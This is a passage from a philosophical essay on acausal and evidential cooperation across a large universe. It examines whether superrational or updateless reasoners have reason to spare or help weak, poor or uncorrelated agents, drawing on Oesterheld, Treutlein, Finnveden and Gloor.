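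The weak would also receive more than Hume's gentle usage. A civilization would want a stronger one to leave it its planets and freedom, not merely to kill it painlessly. It therefore has a reason to leave weaker civilizations theirs, which comes close to respecting their property. It may even have a reason to cure their diseases, since the cure would help them far more than it would burden the civilization providing it. Gauthier's proviso would not require this help. How large a share the weak should receive is a separate question.

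The result depends on Oesterheld's form of acausal cooperation. In what people usually call acausal trade, two agents predict each other, and each cooperates only if the other does. LessWrong's *Acausal trade*, a reference page on an online forum, states that this works only if the weaker side can do something worthwhile for the stronger. The same condition excludes Hume's creatures from mutual advantage. Oesterheld's argument avoids it because others can reward the weak civilization's benefactor.

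Concealment matters in the story because it stops the civilizations from learning their ranks. Oesterheld suggests that they might conceal themselves partly for this reason, since a civilization that hides has evidence that others are hiding too. If they all displayed their power, the strongest would discover that it had nobody to fear. But each civilization would like to know whether it is the strongest, and hiding does not stop it from searching for the others. Its only acausal reason not to search is that doing so would be evidence that others are searching too, and cooperation might then break down, starting with the strongest.

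### The party at the top

Hobbes reserved irresistible power for God. A civilization would find it hard to be sure that nobody was stronger. It might also need to be very sure, because the stakes differ from those in the donation ladder. Suppose that plundering a weaker civilization is worth 1 and being spared by a stronger one is worth 100. With perfect correlation, restraint is the better choice if the chance of meeting a stronger civilization is more than 1 percent.

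A weaker correlation raises this figure. If showing restraint makes a stronger civilization only ten percentage points more likely to do the same, the chance of meeting one must exceed 10 percent. Only stronger civilizations that could reach us count, since the others cannot harm us. If intelligent life is very rare, even a moderately advanced civilization might reasonably conclude that it has nothing to fear.

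Besides protection, other agents in a large universe can promote a civilization's values in places it will never reach. Oesterheld makes this point with a character, Luca, who cares only about conscious experience and believes that no ordinary computation can produce it. Luca thinks some universes may consist entirely of computation, with inhabitants who feel nothing but can still reason about cooperation and care about what happens in ours. He can promote their values with few resources, but they can do nothing for him in their own worlds. Oesterheld thinks Luca should help them anyway, since other agents may be able to help him.

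A civilization that is the strongest in its region could therefore be a participant like any other. If it cares what happens elsewhere, it can benefit from distant agents, many of whom will gain nothing from it in return. It would lose if agents generally ignored those who cannot repay them, so it has a reason not to ignore the weak civilization nearby.

This reason is weaker than it looks, because the correlation has to concern the right decision. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* describes acausal influence as a property of particular decisions rather than of agents, and notes that it weakens as the agents become less alike. If the strongest civilization spares its neighbours for fear of someone stronger, its choice is little evidence about whether distant agents will promote foreign values. If it plunders because nobody can plunder it, its choice is mainly evidence about other civilizations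 that also know they are the strongest in their regions. That choice is evidence that its values will fare worse elsewhere only if enough of those civilizations could otherwise have promoted them, or if other agents use the same reasoning to decide whom to help.

Neither reason applies to a party that cares only about its own region and knows that it is the strongest there. No other agent can do anything for it that it wants, so its good behaviour cannot be evidence of a future benefit. Evidential decision theory then recommends taking whatever the weak have, as causal decision theory does.

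### Whether the strongest must choose updatelessly

Updateless choice would still restrain such a party, so it matters whether rationality requires choosing that way. The usual test case is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Suppose the coin has landed tails. Paying now gains you nothing, just as cooperating gains No. 1 nothing. But before the toss, a commitment to pay was worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950.

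Oesterheld argues from this kind of case that a rational person would commit herself in advance. Because she cannot foresee every such situation, she would adopt updateless choice as a general policy. This is a good argument for becoming updateless before learning the outcome, but it does not show that someone who never did so, and has already seen the coin land tails, must pay. Oesterheld mentions other arguments that would apply even to her, but he calls them complicated and "not well-established" and does not rely on them. He accepts that No. 1 does better by defecting if she is not already updateless when she learns her position.

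Whether the strongest civilization has reason to spare the weak may then depend on its history. If it considered the question while it was young and unsure of its rank, it had a reason to commit to sparing them. A civilization that established its supremacy before considering the question never stood to gain from such a commitment. A causal decision theorist would have had no reason to commit even while unsure of its rank, because its commitment would not affect civilizations that already exist elsewhere.

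A civilization that did bind itself still faces MacIntosh's objection that it seems rational to drop a commitment once keeping it no longer benefits you. The case for keeping it is weaker here than in Gauthier's example, where the other player has at least kept her side of the bargain, because the strongest civilization has received nothing from anyone above it. Drescher's transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem doesn't support keeping it either, because the chooser there can see the million, while the strongest civilization sees no reward.

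One could reply that the strong civilization might have been weak, and should act as it would have wanted the strong to act in that case. But a civilization that knows it is strong needs a further reason to care what it would have wanted if it hadn't known, as does the selfish person in Carruthers's answer to Regan. People who find the updateless policy compelling on reflection will think they have such a reason, and the policy explains how cooperation could survive knowledge of who is strongest. No argument so far, however, shows that a civilization without that conviction would be irrational to plunder.

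### Norms and alliances that include the weak

Civilizations that never meet might also arrive at common norms. Each could ask which rules almost any reasoner would support, knowing that others are asking the same question. This would be easier than working out a separate bargain with every possible civilization. Rules about boundaries are good candidates, because reasoners with very different values can all recognize the edge of a body or a planet. One such rule would require civilizations to get each other's consent before visiting. And since most species want to survive, few would support a norm that allowed others to wipe them out.

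Such norms might give a weak civilization some protection even if nobody had its interests particularly in mind. But they do not enforce themselves; humans often violate one another's boundaries. A visitor that gains nothing from our consent also needs a reason to ask for it. A civilization that knew it was all-powerful would probably have no interest in such norms, and interest is likely to decline gradually as civilizations approach that level of power. The powerful may therefore accept only norms that require little of them.

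*It's a ‘superrational’ extension of the proven optimality of cooperation*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that cooperating with weaker agents is the best long-term strategy for agents at every level of power, because any agent may one day meet a stronger one. According to the post, an agent that treats the weak well joins an alliance whose stronger members will recognize what it has done and spare it in turn. The post calls this "vertical reciprocity".

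The author argues that if the strong instead cooperated only with those above a certain level of power, still stronger agents could set a higher threshold and exclude them. Oesterheld thinks cooperators can safely exclude agents who do not cooperate superrationally at all, but he similarly warns that anyone who looks for a narrower rule in her own favour should expect others to do the same.

The alliance combines two mechanisms. If stronger members check how an agent has treated the weak, the agent has a causal reason to behave well, even if its choices are not correlated with anyone's. But the stronger members also need a reason to reward it. They may fear the judgment of someone stronger still, though the strongest member has no one to fear. If the others know who that is, the second strongest has no reason to fear its judgment, and so on down the ranks, so this version unravels too.

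One commenter on the post answers with a fable about lions and gazelles. The author warns the lions that there may be dragons, who will punish them for their cruelty. The lions see no dragons and go on eating. Even if some lions believe in dragons, the others eat more gazelles and have more offspring. Another commenter doubts that a civilization that had made room for weaker allies would defeat one that had seized everything it could.

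The author replies that a universe about 13.8 billion years old may well contain older and stronger civilizations, and that meeting a hostile one would be fatal. The author concedes that if life is rare enough, or if the expansion of the universe keeps civilizations far enough apart, a strong party might be justified in ignoring the alliance. But the second commenter points out that if life is rare, sparing the weak takes few resources, because there are so few of them. The author expects the alliance to concentrate on its own power at first and to keep weak civilizations safe on small "islands". The strong could spare the resources for this even if they thought dragons unlikely, but they would keep almost everything else for themselves.

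## The beggar and the millionaire: how much weight the weak receive

A strong civilization that keeps its weaker neighbours safe on small islands has included them without giving them much. The same can happen in an acausal compromise. The compromise utility function is a weighted sum with a term for every participant, including the weak, but a participant with a tiny weight will hardly affect what the others do.

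### Why the compromise is a weighted sum

Oesterheld derives the weighted sum from the modest condition that the compromise should rank one gamble at least as high as another if every participant likes it at least as much. A theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi shows that any compromise that meets this condition and ranks gambles by their expected value must be equivalent to a weighted sum of the participants' utilities.

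Suppose a coin toss gives one party 10 and the other nothing on heads, and the reverse on tails. Each party expects 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and a certain 5 each, and the compromise must rank them equally too. A rule that multiplied the two utilities would score the certain outcome 25 and either result of the toss 0, so it would give up some utility to avoid a gamble that neither party minds. A weighted sum never does this. But it doesn't favour equality as such, so a benefit to a beggar counts for more than a benefit to a millionaire only if it is larger or carries a greater weight.

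The theorem does not determine the weights. Even a sum that puts all the weight on one participant meets the condition. The meaning of equal weights is also unclear, because multiplying all of someone's utilities by 100 changes none of her choices but makes her values count a hundred times as much in the sum.

If participants give their own values extra weight, as they may be tempted to, they can all end up worse off. Suppose two participants each choose between 10 for herself and 11 for the other. If each gives the other's values four fifths of the weight of her own, she counts the 11 as only 8.8 and keeps the 10. Both then get 10, when they would have had 11 each if both had given. Oesterheld was only moderately confident that every biased compromise wastes something in this way. Treutlein later proved it in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) for cases in which what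 happens in different regions adds up and the available trade-offs change smoothly. In those cases, participants who maximize different sums always miss an outcome that would be better for some of them and worse for none.

This is a good argument against favouring oneself, but not against favouring the strong. If everyone, including the beggar, counted the millionaire's values a hundred times as heavily as the beggar's, they would all maximize the same sum and waste nothing.

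### The millionaire's loss

Harsanyi proposed giving everyone's utilities equal weight. One argument for this is that people would choose equal weights if they did not yet know whose position they would occupy. Applying equal weights requires putting everyone's utilities on the same scale, for example by counting each party's worst outcome as 0 and best outcome as 1. Oesterheld objects that, under equal weights, a millionaire would devote half her resources to a beggar's wishes and receive little in return.

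Suppose the millionaire has 100 units of resources and the beggar has 1. Each unit produces 1 for its owner's values. A tenth of each party's resources could instead produce 3 per unit for the other's values, perhaps because each lives where the things the other wants are easy to make. For now, assume that each can count on the other to follow the same rule.

| | Millionaire gets | Beggar gets |
|---|---|---|
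| **No trade** | 100 | 1 |
| **Both give every such unit** | 90.3 | 30.9 |
| **Millionaire gives all she can without losing** | 100 | 1.8 |
| **Equal gains** | 100.2 | 1.2 |
| **Gains proportional to resources** | 100.27 | 1.003 |

If both give every such unit, the millionaire gives up 10 and receives 0.3, while the beggar gives up 0.1 and receives 30. Together they have 20.2 more than before, but the millionaire has lost 9.7. If she must not lose, she can give at most 0.3 units, because that is all she gets from him, and the beggar ends up with at most 1.8.

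The millionaire's loss under equal weights also makes the beggar's acceptance of them weak evidence that she will accept, since he has an obvious reason to agree and she has an obvious reason to refuse. A rule that plainly favours one side may therefore break the correlation that acausal cooperation depends on.

Oesterheld's remedy is to choose weights that give every participant the same expected gain from the compromise. In the example, each party then gives a tenth of a unit and gains 0.2. He adds that gains should probably be proportional to the resources behind each set of values. Otherwise an agent whose values are already well represented in the compromise would have little reason to join. But with proportional gains, both parties in the example become about 0.27 percent better off, and the millionaire remains a hundred times richer than the beggar.

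Oesterheld does not claim that suitable weights always exist. In this example, the millionaire should give all ten units if her values carry less than three times the weight of the beggar's. If they carry more, she should give nothing, but the beggar should still give his tenth of a unit, leaving him with 0.9. Both can gain only if the ratio is exactly three to one, and in that case the weighted sum does not determine how much she should give. This problem would disappear if each further unit she gave helped the beggar less than the one before, because her giving would change gradually as the weights changed.

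### Bargaining between known parties

Oesterheld considers variance normalization a promising way to set the weights. It rescales each party's utilities to have the same variance across possible outcomes, which under certain assumptions gives every party the same voting power. Treutlein objects that this can still leave someone worse off. In one of his examples, a party can give up 1 to provide 3 for another party that cannot help in return. The two parties' utilities already have the same variance, so they count equally, and the sum is largest when the first party helps and gets nothing back. Treutlein thinks a rational agent would refuse any compromise she expected to lose from.

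He therefore chooses the outcome first and works back to the weights. He suggests the Nash bargaining solution as a likely point of agreement. This is the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains. In the example, the millionaire gives a sixth of a unit and ends up with 100.13, while the beggar ends up with 1.4. The result does not depend on the units used to measure each party's utility.

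Gauthier's original rule, which makes the largest relative concession as small as possible, gives the same division. The millionaire could gain at most 0.27 and the beggar at most 0.8 without making the other party lose, and each gets half of that maximum. So an acausal bargain between two parties who know their positions can be exactly the one a mutual-advantage theorist would recommend. The beggar gets something because he has a tenth of a unit to offer, and he would get nothing if he had nothing to offer and there were no other parties.

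The non-agreement point also affects how much weight the weak receive. Treutlein mostly assumes that without a compromise each party would pursue its own goals. He also considers a version in which parties choose their fallback actions to strengthen their bargaining positions, as people do when they make threats. This can leave a party worse off than if nobody had cooperated. He thinks threats are probably less relevant among agents who never bargain. Distant agents also cannot attack each other, but a strong civilization can attack a weak neighbour. If it counts plunder as its fallback, the neighbour has to bargain from what it would have left after being plundered, like the slaves in Gauthier's parable.

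### Unequal numbers and weak correlations

Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* (evidential cooperation in large worlds) drops the assumption, made so far, that each party can count on the other. Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount he likes. Each believes that cooperating makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate. Both then expect to gain if Bob sends between $2 and $2.50. Finnveden suggests $2.33 as the natural choice, since it gives each an expected gain of about 17 cents.

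In a large universe, many agents share Alice's values and many share Bob's. Let *L* be the amount one side can provide for the other's values by giving up 1 for its own. Let *R* be its correlation with agents on the other side divided by its correlation with agents on its own side. If at least one side can adjust how much it gives, a deal that benefits both is possible when

*L*₁ × *L*₂ × *R*₁ × *R*₂ > 1.

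For the millionaire and the beggar, each *L* is 3. If each *R* is one half, the product is 2.25 and a deal is possible. If each *R* is one quarter, the product is about 0.56 and no deal can benefit both. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't, which would make *R* small and rule out many deals for both rich and poor.

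Neither the number of agents on each side nor their wealth appears in the formula, because the terms can be as lopsided as necessary. The beggar can therefore still make a deal, but his poverty limits how much he can expect from it.

In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden estimates how much weight we should give to the values of a randomly chosen civilization. He guesses that we already care about its values 18 percent as much as about our own, because they partly overlap with ours. He also guesses that our correlation with civilizations that don't share our values is a third as strong as with those that do. Together, these guesses raise the weight from 18 to about 45 percent. Finnveden doesn't trust these numbers. He also assumes that all civilizations have similar opportunities to help, so his model doesn't distinguish weak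 ones from strong ones.

The number of agents who hold a set of values affects how much weight those values should get. A hundred beggars who share values have as much to offer as the millionaire. If both sides give away every unit that helps the other side more than their own, each ends up with 120. In *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, Lukas Gloor proposes that each value system should benefit in proportion to how common and how powerful its supporters are. Weak agents could then do well if their values were common, but would get very little if their values were unusual.

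Gloor lists many other differences between participants, including how much they know about what distant agents want, which values their skills suit them to help, and how hard their own values are for anyone to promote. He recommends variance normalization for values that are hard to promote, so that a rare chance to do a great deal for them becomes especially important. This helps people who hold such values, whether or not they are poor. The beggar's values are easy to promote, but he lacks the means to promote anyone else's.

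Gloor also warns against "superrationalizing", or following a rule that favours oneself while believing it is impartial. He imagines Straightforwardists, whose priorities most participants share, and Complicatedists, whose priorities are unusual. A Straightforwardist may decide it is enough to do whatever helps many value systems at once. This rule is convenient for her, but a Complicatedist has no similar reason to adopt it. The powerful could make the same mistake by adopting a rule under which everyone helps those who can best help others.

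### Leaving out those who contribute little

Even if everybody gains from a compromise, some participants may do better by forming a smaller one. Treutlein gives an example with two productive parties and one that can do little for the others. Without cooperation, each gets 3. If the two productive parties cooperate only with each other, they get 5 each. If all three cooperate, the Nash bargaining solution gives each productive party 4.33 and the weak contributor 5.67. The productive parties would therefore do better to leave, and the weak contributor would then get only 3.

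Vanderschraaf's providers could gain by leaving out people who can never provide, and millionaires could likewise gain by leaving out a beggar. Suppose there are two millionaires, with different values, and one beggar. If the millionaires give all their transferable units to each other, each ends up with 120. If each gives half of these units to the beggar instead, each ends up with about 105 and the beggar with about 31. Including him is better for the millionaires than not cooperating at all, but it leaves each of them about 15 worse off than excluding him.

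Unlike Vanderschraaf's providers, a superrational millionaire has a reason to include the beggar. If she leaves out beggars because they contribute too little, she should expect billionaires to leave out millionaires on the same grounds. But as in the donation ladder, this gives her no reason to include him if she is sure that nobody is richer than she is.

A compromise between others may also harm outsiders. Finnveden describes a game in which each of two partners can press a button that gives the other partner $3 but takes $1 from the presser and $1 from an outsider. If both press, each partner gains $2 and the outsider loses $2. The outsider also has a button, which takes $1 from him and gives each partner $1. If all three press, their combined gain is only $3. That is not enough to leave each partner with at least $2 and the outsider with no loss, so the partners have no reason to compensate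 him fully. Finnveden suggests that he might cooperate anyway, in the hope of losing $1.50 instead of $2. Even then, a weak agent in this position would be worse off than if nobody had thought of acausal cooperation.

### Before the parties know their positions

Suppose the millionaire and the beggar choose a policy before they learn who will be which, and each has an even chance of either position. If both give every unit that benefits the other more than the giver, each gets 60.6 on average, compared with 50.5 without trade and 50.9 if the millionaire gives only as much as she can without losing. Full giving is the best policy in the table as long as the probability of becoming the millionaire is below 75 percent.

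The beggar's share therefore depends heavily on what the parties know. If they know their positions and each must gain, he receives roughly what his resources can buy, as he would from a bargain for mutual advantage. He can receive thirty times as much if they don't know their positions. The millionaire still ends up with almost three times as much as he does, because most of her units would do nothing for him. The parties do not aim at equality, so she would also keep a unit that was worth 1 to her but would produce only 0.9 for him.

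Someone who makes updateless choices would keep to the policy after learning her position. Oesterheld illustrates this with two people who will each control a machine that makes cake. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite preference. Each will be able to send one cake to himself or 1.2 cakes to the other, but neither knows yet which flavour the machines will make. If a cake is worth 2 to the person who prefers its flavour and 1 to the other, they average 1.5 each if both keep their own cake, 1.8 if both send their cake to the other, and 2.2 if all the cake goes to whoever prefers the flavour. Both should therefore agree in advance to the last arrangement. If they then learn that the machines make vanilla, the strawberry lover will get nothing, and would do better if they changed the weights.

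Oesterheld recommends committing to the original weights, though he doubts that participants in a large universe will ever learn enough to want to change them much. A compromise that goes against a participant here may still benefit her values elsewhere. This argument is more convincing to a millionaire who knows only that she is rich on her own planet than to one who knows how her values fare everywhere.

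Gloor is more sceptical. He accepts that two brothers might sensibly agree, before they know who will be hungrier, that the hungrier one should get more of the pizza. But he doubts that participants in a large universe were ever that ignorant of their positions, since even people who have thought little about the subject have some idea of whether their values stand to gain. Someone who commits because she expects to gain cannot take her own commitment as evidence that those who expect to lose will do the same. The beggar's support for updateless weights would then be no better evidence of what the millionaire will support than his support for equal weights was.

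A commenter on the online post *Acausal normalcy* proposes giving the moral norms of the powerful more weight than those of the weak, but somewhat less than in proportion to their power, because the powerful are unsure how they rank. Nobody has derived how much less, and the answer depends on how unsure the powerful are. In the example, a party certain of being the millionaire will give at most 0.3 units. A party that must choose before finding out, and thinks it has a 70 percent chance of being the millionaire, should commit to giving all ten.

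## Reasoners whose choices are not correlated with ours

The beggar has a claim on the millionaire, however small, because they reason alike. Oesterheld describes Alice, who lacks only this similarity. She is a causal decision theorist who would defect in a prisoner's dilemma even against her own copy. She is conscious and can suffer, and she need not be weak, poor or stupid. The many philosophers who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem resemble her.

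Mutual-advantage theories can include Alice because she can work, trade and retaliate. Her neighbours therefore gain by making agreements with her, at least where they can check that she keeps them. Acausal cooperation may give them no further reason to help her. If she were also too weak to bargain, they might have no reason to help her under either theory.

### What our choices tell us about Alice's

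An uncorrelated agent can be predictable. Alice defects whatever anyone else does, so she is very easy to predict, and our own choice tells us nothing about hers. Oesterheld's general principle is that if you do something only for a certain reason, your doing it is no evidence about what people who don't accept that reason will do. Anna knows she is bandaging her wounded arm to stop the bleeding, so she doesn't conclude that people tend to put bandages on things. Similarly, a player who cooperates because of the argument for superrationality learns nothing about whether 19 others who are known to make fun of it will cooperate.

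The same is true of a saint who helps everyone unconditionally. Her help is already certain, so our helping her cannot make it more likely. She would treat us much better than Alice would, but her choices are as uncorrelated with ours as Alice's are.

When Hofstadter tried a version of his donation game on twenty friends and colleagues, fourteen defected and six cooperated. The philosopher Daniel Dennett cooperated because he would rather be swindled than swindle someone else. Another player didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector, and a third tossed a coin. None of the three cooperated on the grounds that his choice was evidence about the others' choices, so the number of cooperators is a poor measure of how many people took part in acausal cooperation.

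Oesterheld also discusses an experiment that points the other way, a variant of the prisoner's dilemma devised by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. Players defected 97 percent of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 84 percent when they knew the other had cooperated, and only 63 percent when they didn't know. One would expect this if people treat their own choice as evidence of the other player's, because it stops being evidence once they know what the other chose. The usual explanation, however, is that people are inconsistent.

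Drescher thinks people already take acausal considerations into account without having a theory of them. Oesterheld leans towards thinking that people have no strong acausal intuitions in everyday life, and that someone who takes the argument seriously is therefore not strongly correlated with the average person. If Oesterheld is right, Alice is a fairly ordinary case, and most people are at best marginal participants in acausal cooperation.

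### How strong the correlation must be

Suppose two people can each give the other a benefit *b* by giving up *c*. Let P(C|C) be the probability that the other person helps if I help, and P(C|D) the probability that the other person helps if I don't. Helping is then worth P(C|C) × *b* to me, and not helping is worth P(C|D) × *b* + *c*. Helping is better if

*b* > *c* / [P(C|C) − P(C|D)].

With perfect correlation, the difference in the denominator is 1, and any benefit larger than the cost is enough. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the difference is 0.6, so the benefit must be more than 5/3 of the cost. Giving up $3 to provide $5 would only break even, because I expect $4 either way. If the difference is only 0.01, the benefit must be more than a hundred times the cost. The required benefit grows without limit as the difference approaches zero. With Alice the difference is exactly zero,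 so even if I could save her life with almost no effort, doing so would be no evidence that she would do anything for me.

The difference could also be negative, so that my helping made the other person less likely to help. Oesterheld expects this to be rare, because it would require someone to reason much as we do and then do the opposite, and evolution is unlikely to favour such minds. Negative correlation within a group is also mathematically limited. If Ann always does the opposite of Bob, and Bob the opposite of Carl, then Ann and Carl always agree. Among *n* agents who each either cooperate or defect, the average covariance between pairs, a measure of how far their choices vary together, can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/[4(*n* − 1)]. For a thousand agents, the lower limit is about −0.00025.

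In a large universe, many weak correlations can add up. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99 percent of agents are not correlated with us at all, but that the rest number a billion and our cooperation makes each of them one percentage point more likely to cooperate. We should then expect ten million more cooperators if we cooperate. If their choices are mostly independent of one another, some increase is almost certain, just as someone who draws many balls from a box in which one in a thousand is blue will almost certainly draw a few blue ones.

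Large numbers don't always lower the threshold, however. If each of the billion participants can help only one other, chosen at random, my cooperation raises my own chance of receiving help by one percentage point, and the benefit must still exceed a hundred times what I give up by helping. The numbers matter when participants care about what happens everywhere, since each of the ten million extra cooperators may then do something I value. As in the suffering reducer's case, the result then also depends on how strongly I am correlated with distant agents who share my values. Adding more reasoners like Alice makes no difference, because their choices have zero correlation with mine.

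### The rule that only participants need help

Oesterheld concludes that participants can exclude all agents who do not cooperate superrationally at all. He usually objects to exclusions because others would exclude us on similar grounds, but that objection does not apply here. Anyone deciding on superrational grounds whether to exclude non-participants is herself a participant, so she knows this rule will never exclude her. He thinks any stricter rule would be risky.

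Suppose one player in five on a very long donation ladder is an Alice, who always keeps her $2. The other players' choices are perfectly correlated, and everyone can see who is who. If we ignore the two ends of the ladder, the averages are as follows.

| Participants give $5 to | Average for a participant | Average for an Alice |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| **Whoever is next** | $4.00 | $6.00 |
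| **The next player, if she is a participant** | $4.40 | $2.00 |

The Alices do best if participants help whoever is next, because they receive gifts without giving any. If participants help only one another, each saves an average of 40 cents and receives just as much as before.

This saving depends on being able to tell participants from non-participants. Let *m* be the probability that a participant mistakes another participant for an Alice. Each mistake saves the giver $2 but deprives the other player of $5, so the average for a participant falls to 4.40 − 2.40*m* dollars. If *m* is more than one sixth, participants would do better to help everyone. Oesterheld's defence therefore requires both that I am a participant and that others can see that I am.

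If Alice lived among participants, she would have an ordinary causal reason to pretend to be one. They could try to catch her, but Oesterheld warns that time spent worrying about how others might cheat is also correlated, so distant participants would probably waste effort in the same way. The rule may therefore be worth applying only when someone is obviously not a participant.

### Why a recipient would have to be a participant

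The rule seems odd in a theory that doesn't require recipients to return the help they receive. On the ladder, I have a reason to help the player below me because my choice is evidence about what the player above me will do. If *d* is how much my giving raises the probability that the player above gives, the condition for giving is *d* × *b* > *c*. The recipient's probabilities don't appear in it. The recipient's correlation with me appears in the two-player formula only because the recipient in that game is also my potential benefactor.

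The two-player formula therefore gives the wrong answer when help goes only one way. Suppose I have watched the player below me make her choice. My choice is no longer evidence about hers, even if she reasons exactly as I do, so the formula gives me no reason to help her. But the player above me still gives me a reason to help her. Oesterheld says further research is needed to find out whether it is generally more important to benefit those with whom we are more strongly correlated.

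Participation matters for a different reason. I can choose between a policy of helping whoever is next and a policy of helping only participants. Both are evidence that the player above me will help me, but the second saves me money. So acausal cooperation is compatible with helping Alice, and would give participants a reason to help her if they could not separate the two policies. When they can, it gives a selfish participant no reason to pay for her inclusion.

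The point is clearer when correlations run in only one direction. Suppose that Xavier's choice is evidence about Yvonne's, hers about Zoe's, and Zoe's about Xavier's, but not the reverse. If Xavier helps Yvonne, he has evidence that she will likewise help Zoe, the person her own choice is evidence about, so he gains nothing. If he instead helps Zoe, whose choice is evidence about his, he has evidence that Yvonne will follow the same pattern and help him. Each of them should therefore help the person whose choice is evidence about their own, even though that person may be unable to reciprocate. Alice's choices are not evidence about anyone's in this circle, so the three lose nothing by leaving her out.

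### Whether a participant could have been left out

Updateless choice protected the weak and the poor because someone choosing a policy in advance might turn out to be either. She might also want to protect Alice if she thought she could turn out to be Alice. With the payoffs in the table, a policy of helping whoever is next is better for her if her chance of becoming an Alice is more than one in eleven.

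But a person who chooses updatelessly can later discover that she is poor, whereas she cannot discover that she has never reasoned updatelessly, because she is already doing so. To give Alice's position any weight, she would have to imagine choosing before she had any particular way of choosing. Rawls's veil could hide her way of choosing from her, but a selfish person would need a reason to go behind the veil, as she would in Regan's argument for protecting animals.

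A participant may have more reason to worry about her own past. Her civilization now cooperates superrationally, but it probably existed for a long time before anyone in it thought of the idea. If stronger civilizations had spared only those that already accepted the idea, they could have destroyed hers during that time. An updateless agent who counts that earlier period among the positions she might have been in would therefore want protection for civilizations that have not yet considered the idea.

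If the weak civilization that still suffers from curable diseases has never heard of acausal cooperation, or if all its inhabitants are like Alice, the participants-only rule removes a stronger civilization's reason to spare it. Oesterheld thinks many agents probably don't know about superrationality, so the argument from the donation ladder may apply to far fewer weak civilizations than it first appears to.

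Oesterheld includes some agents who know less than we do. He imagines universes with such simple laws that their inhabitants have little reason to believe in any other universe, so they cooperate superrationally only with one another. He thinks superrational cooperators in more complicated universes should help these inhabitants anyway, since the cooperators may themselves be unaware of value systems whose supporters can help them. This reasoning gives some support to including a civilization that would accept the argument if it heard it, but not to including Alice, who has heard it and disagrees.

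Even Alice would cooperate in some cases. Suppose she learns this morning that a powerful being will copy her tonight and make the copies play a donation game tomorrow for a thousand times the usual stakes. If she can bind herself today to cooperate, she will, because this will cause the copies to cooperate too. This reasoning does not apply to agents who already exist elsewhere. But if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, the universe constantly splits into branches containing near-copies of her, and she has a causal reason to commit to cooperating with those that will exist later. A real causal decision theorist who is not certain of her theory should also give some weight to the recommendations of rival theories.

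### Clusters of similar reasoners

Correlation comes in degrees, so participants might also favour those who reason most like them. Oesterheld leaves open how far they would form clusters this way, and notes that the question is especially important if correlations are strongest among agents with the same values.

Suppose participants belong to different clusters. Helping someone in my own cluster raises by 0.9 the probability that another member will help me, while helping an outsider raises by only 0.1 the probability that an outsider will help me. If I can decide separately whether to help each group, I should help members of my own cluster when the benefit is more than about 1.1 times what I give up, and outsiders only when it is more than ten times what I give up. Outsiders would still get help in emergencies, but rarely otherwise.

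Oesterheld's warning against narrower rules doesn't clearly prevent a large cluster from favouring its own members. Each member knows that such a rule won't exclude her, and Oesterheld defends the participants-only rule on the same ground. The members do lose something, because outsiders may be able to provide benefits that nobody in the cluster can. A reasoner with few close counterparts loses much more, since she may accept the argument for acausal cooperation, act on it faithfully, and still receive almost nothing.

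At the extreme, we might be correlated only with near-copies of ourselves, who would mostly share our values, so there would be little to trade. Oesterheld doubts that correlations are so narrow, because agents can use the same decision theory to pursue very different goals. They do seem able to, but that leaves open how strongly two agents are correlated if they share a decision theory but differ in upbringing, biology and almost everything they believe.

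Participants could also group themselves by what they want done. Lukas Gloor's post for the Center on Long-Term Risk describes supporters of four value systems working on one shared priority while supporters of four others work on another. Supporters of some value systems might divide their efforts between several such groups. Gloor also considers a policy of helping only the value systems one knows well, which would make it more likely that alien civilizations help only those they know. He calls this reasonable and efficient, and it may be, since people are better at helping those they understand. But a value system that few others have heard of would then depend on its own supporters.

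### Cooperation through mutual prediction

In acausal trade, each party cooperates only if it predicts that the other will. The parties do not have to be similar, so a mind unlike any other could take part if its partner understood it well enough. In this respect, acausal trade is more inclusive than cooperation based on resemblance.

In other respects it demands much more, because in the standard case each party must have a model of the other, such as a copy of the program that makes the other's decisions. One model is enough if the other party can observe what its partner does. If both parties rely on models, the first must work out what the second will do, which depends on what the first will do, and so on without end. Barasz and colleagues showed in 2014 that programs can sometimes avoid this loop by looking for a proof that the other program will cooperate, rather than running that program.

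People can seldom predict one another this precisely, let alone a stranger beyond the visible universe. Oesterheld therefore recommends superrational reasoning to humans, and observes that people usually discuss acausal trade only in connection with superintelligent AI. Requiring mutual prediction would exclude many reasoners who are similar to us but can't model us, as well as those who can model us but have nothing to offer. Alice would probably gain little from mutual prediction, because a partner who predicted her perfectly would foresee that she will defect once nothing she does can affect the partner's choice.

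A trader of this kind would also have no reason to reward the saint. Oesterheld notes that the trader would do even better by defecting against anyone who cooperates unconditionally. Participants who rely on resemblance may also leave her out, but only because helping her is no evidence that others will help them.

### Who matters

Oesterheld rejects the view that only participants count morally, which would imply that Alice's suffering does not matter in itself, however intense. He cares about the welfare of philosophers who disagree with him about decision theory, and presumes that most people do too. He adds that we care about young children and animals, most or all of whom do not reason superrationally. He concludes that superrationality and what we usually call morality "disagree strongly" about who is morally relevant.

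The disagreement is also about whom the theory includes. In another of Oesterheld's examples, twenty pure sadists play a donation game in which the prizes are hours spent torturing a slave. If their choices are correlated strongly enough, each should cooperate, because cooperating is evidence that they will all get more hours to spend torturing. He uses the example to show that a decision theory can serve any goals, including terrible ones. It also shows that participation has little to do with merit, since the sadists all qualify and a slave who reasoned like Alice would not. In a larger compromise, other participants might object to the torture and their objections would count, but the slave's pain would count only if a participant cared about it.

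Acausal cooperation may serve Alice's goals better than it serves Alice herself. If she wants less disease in the world and enough participants elsewhere want the same, they will promote that goal. But they would do as much for it if she had never existed, and her own illness is only one of the cases they want to prevent.

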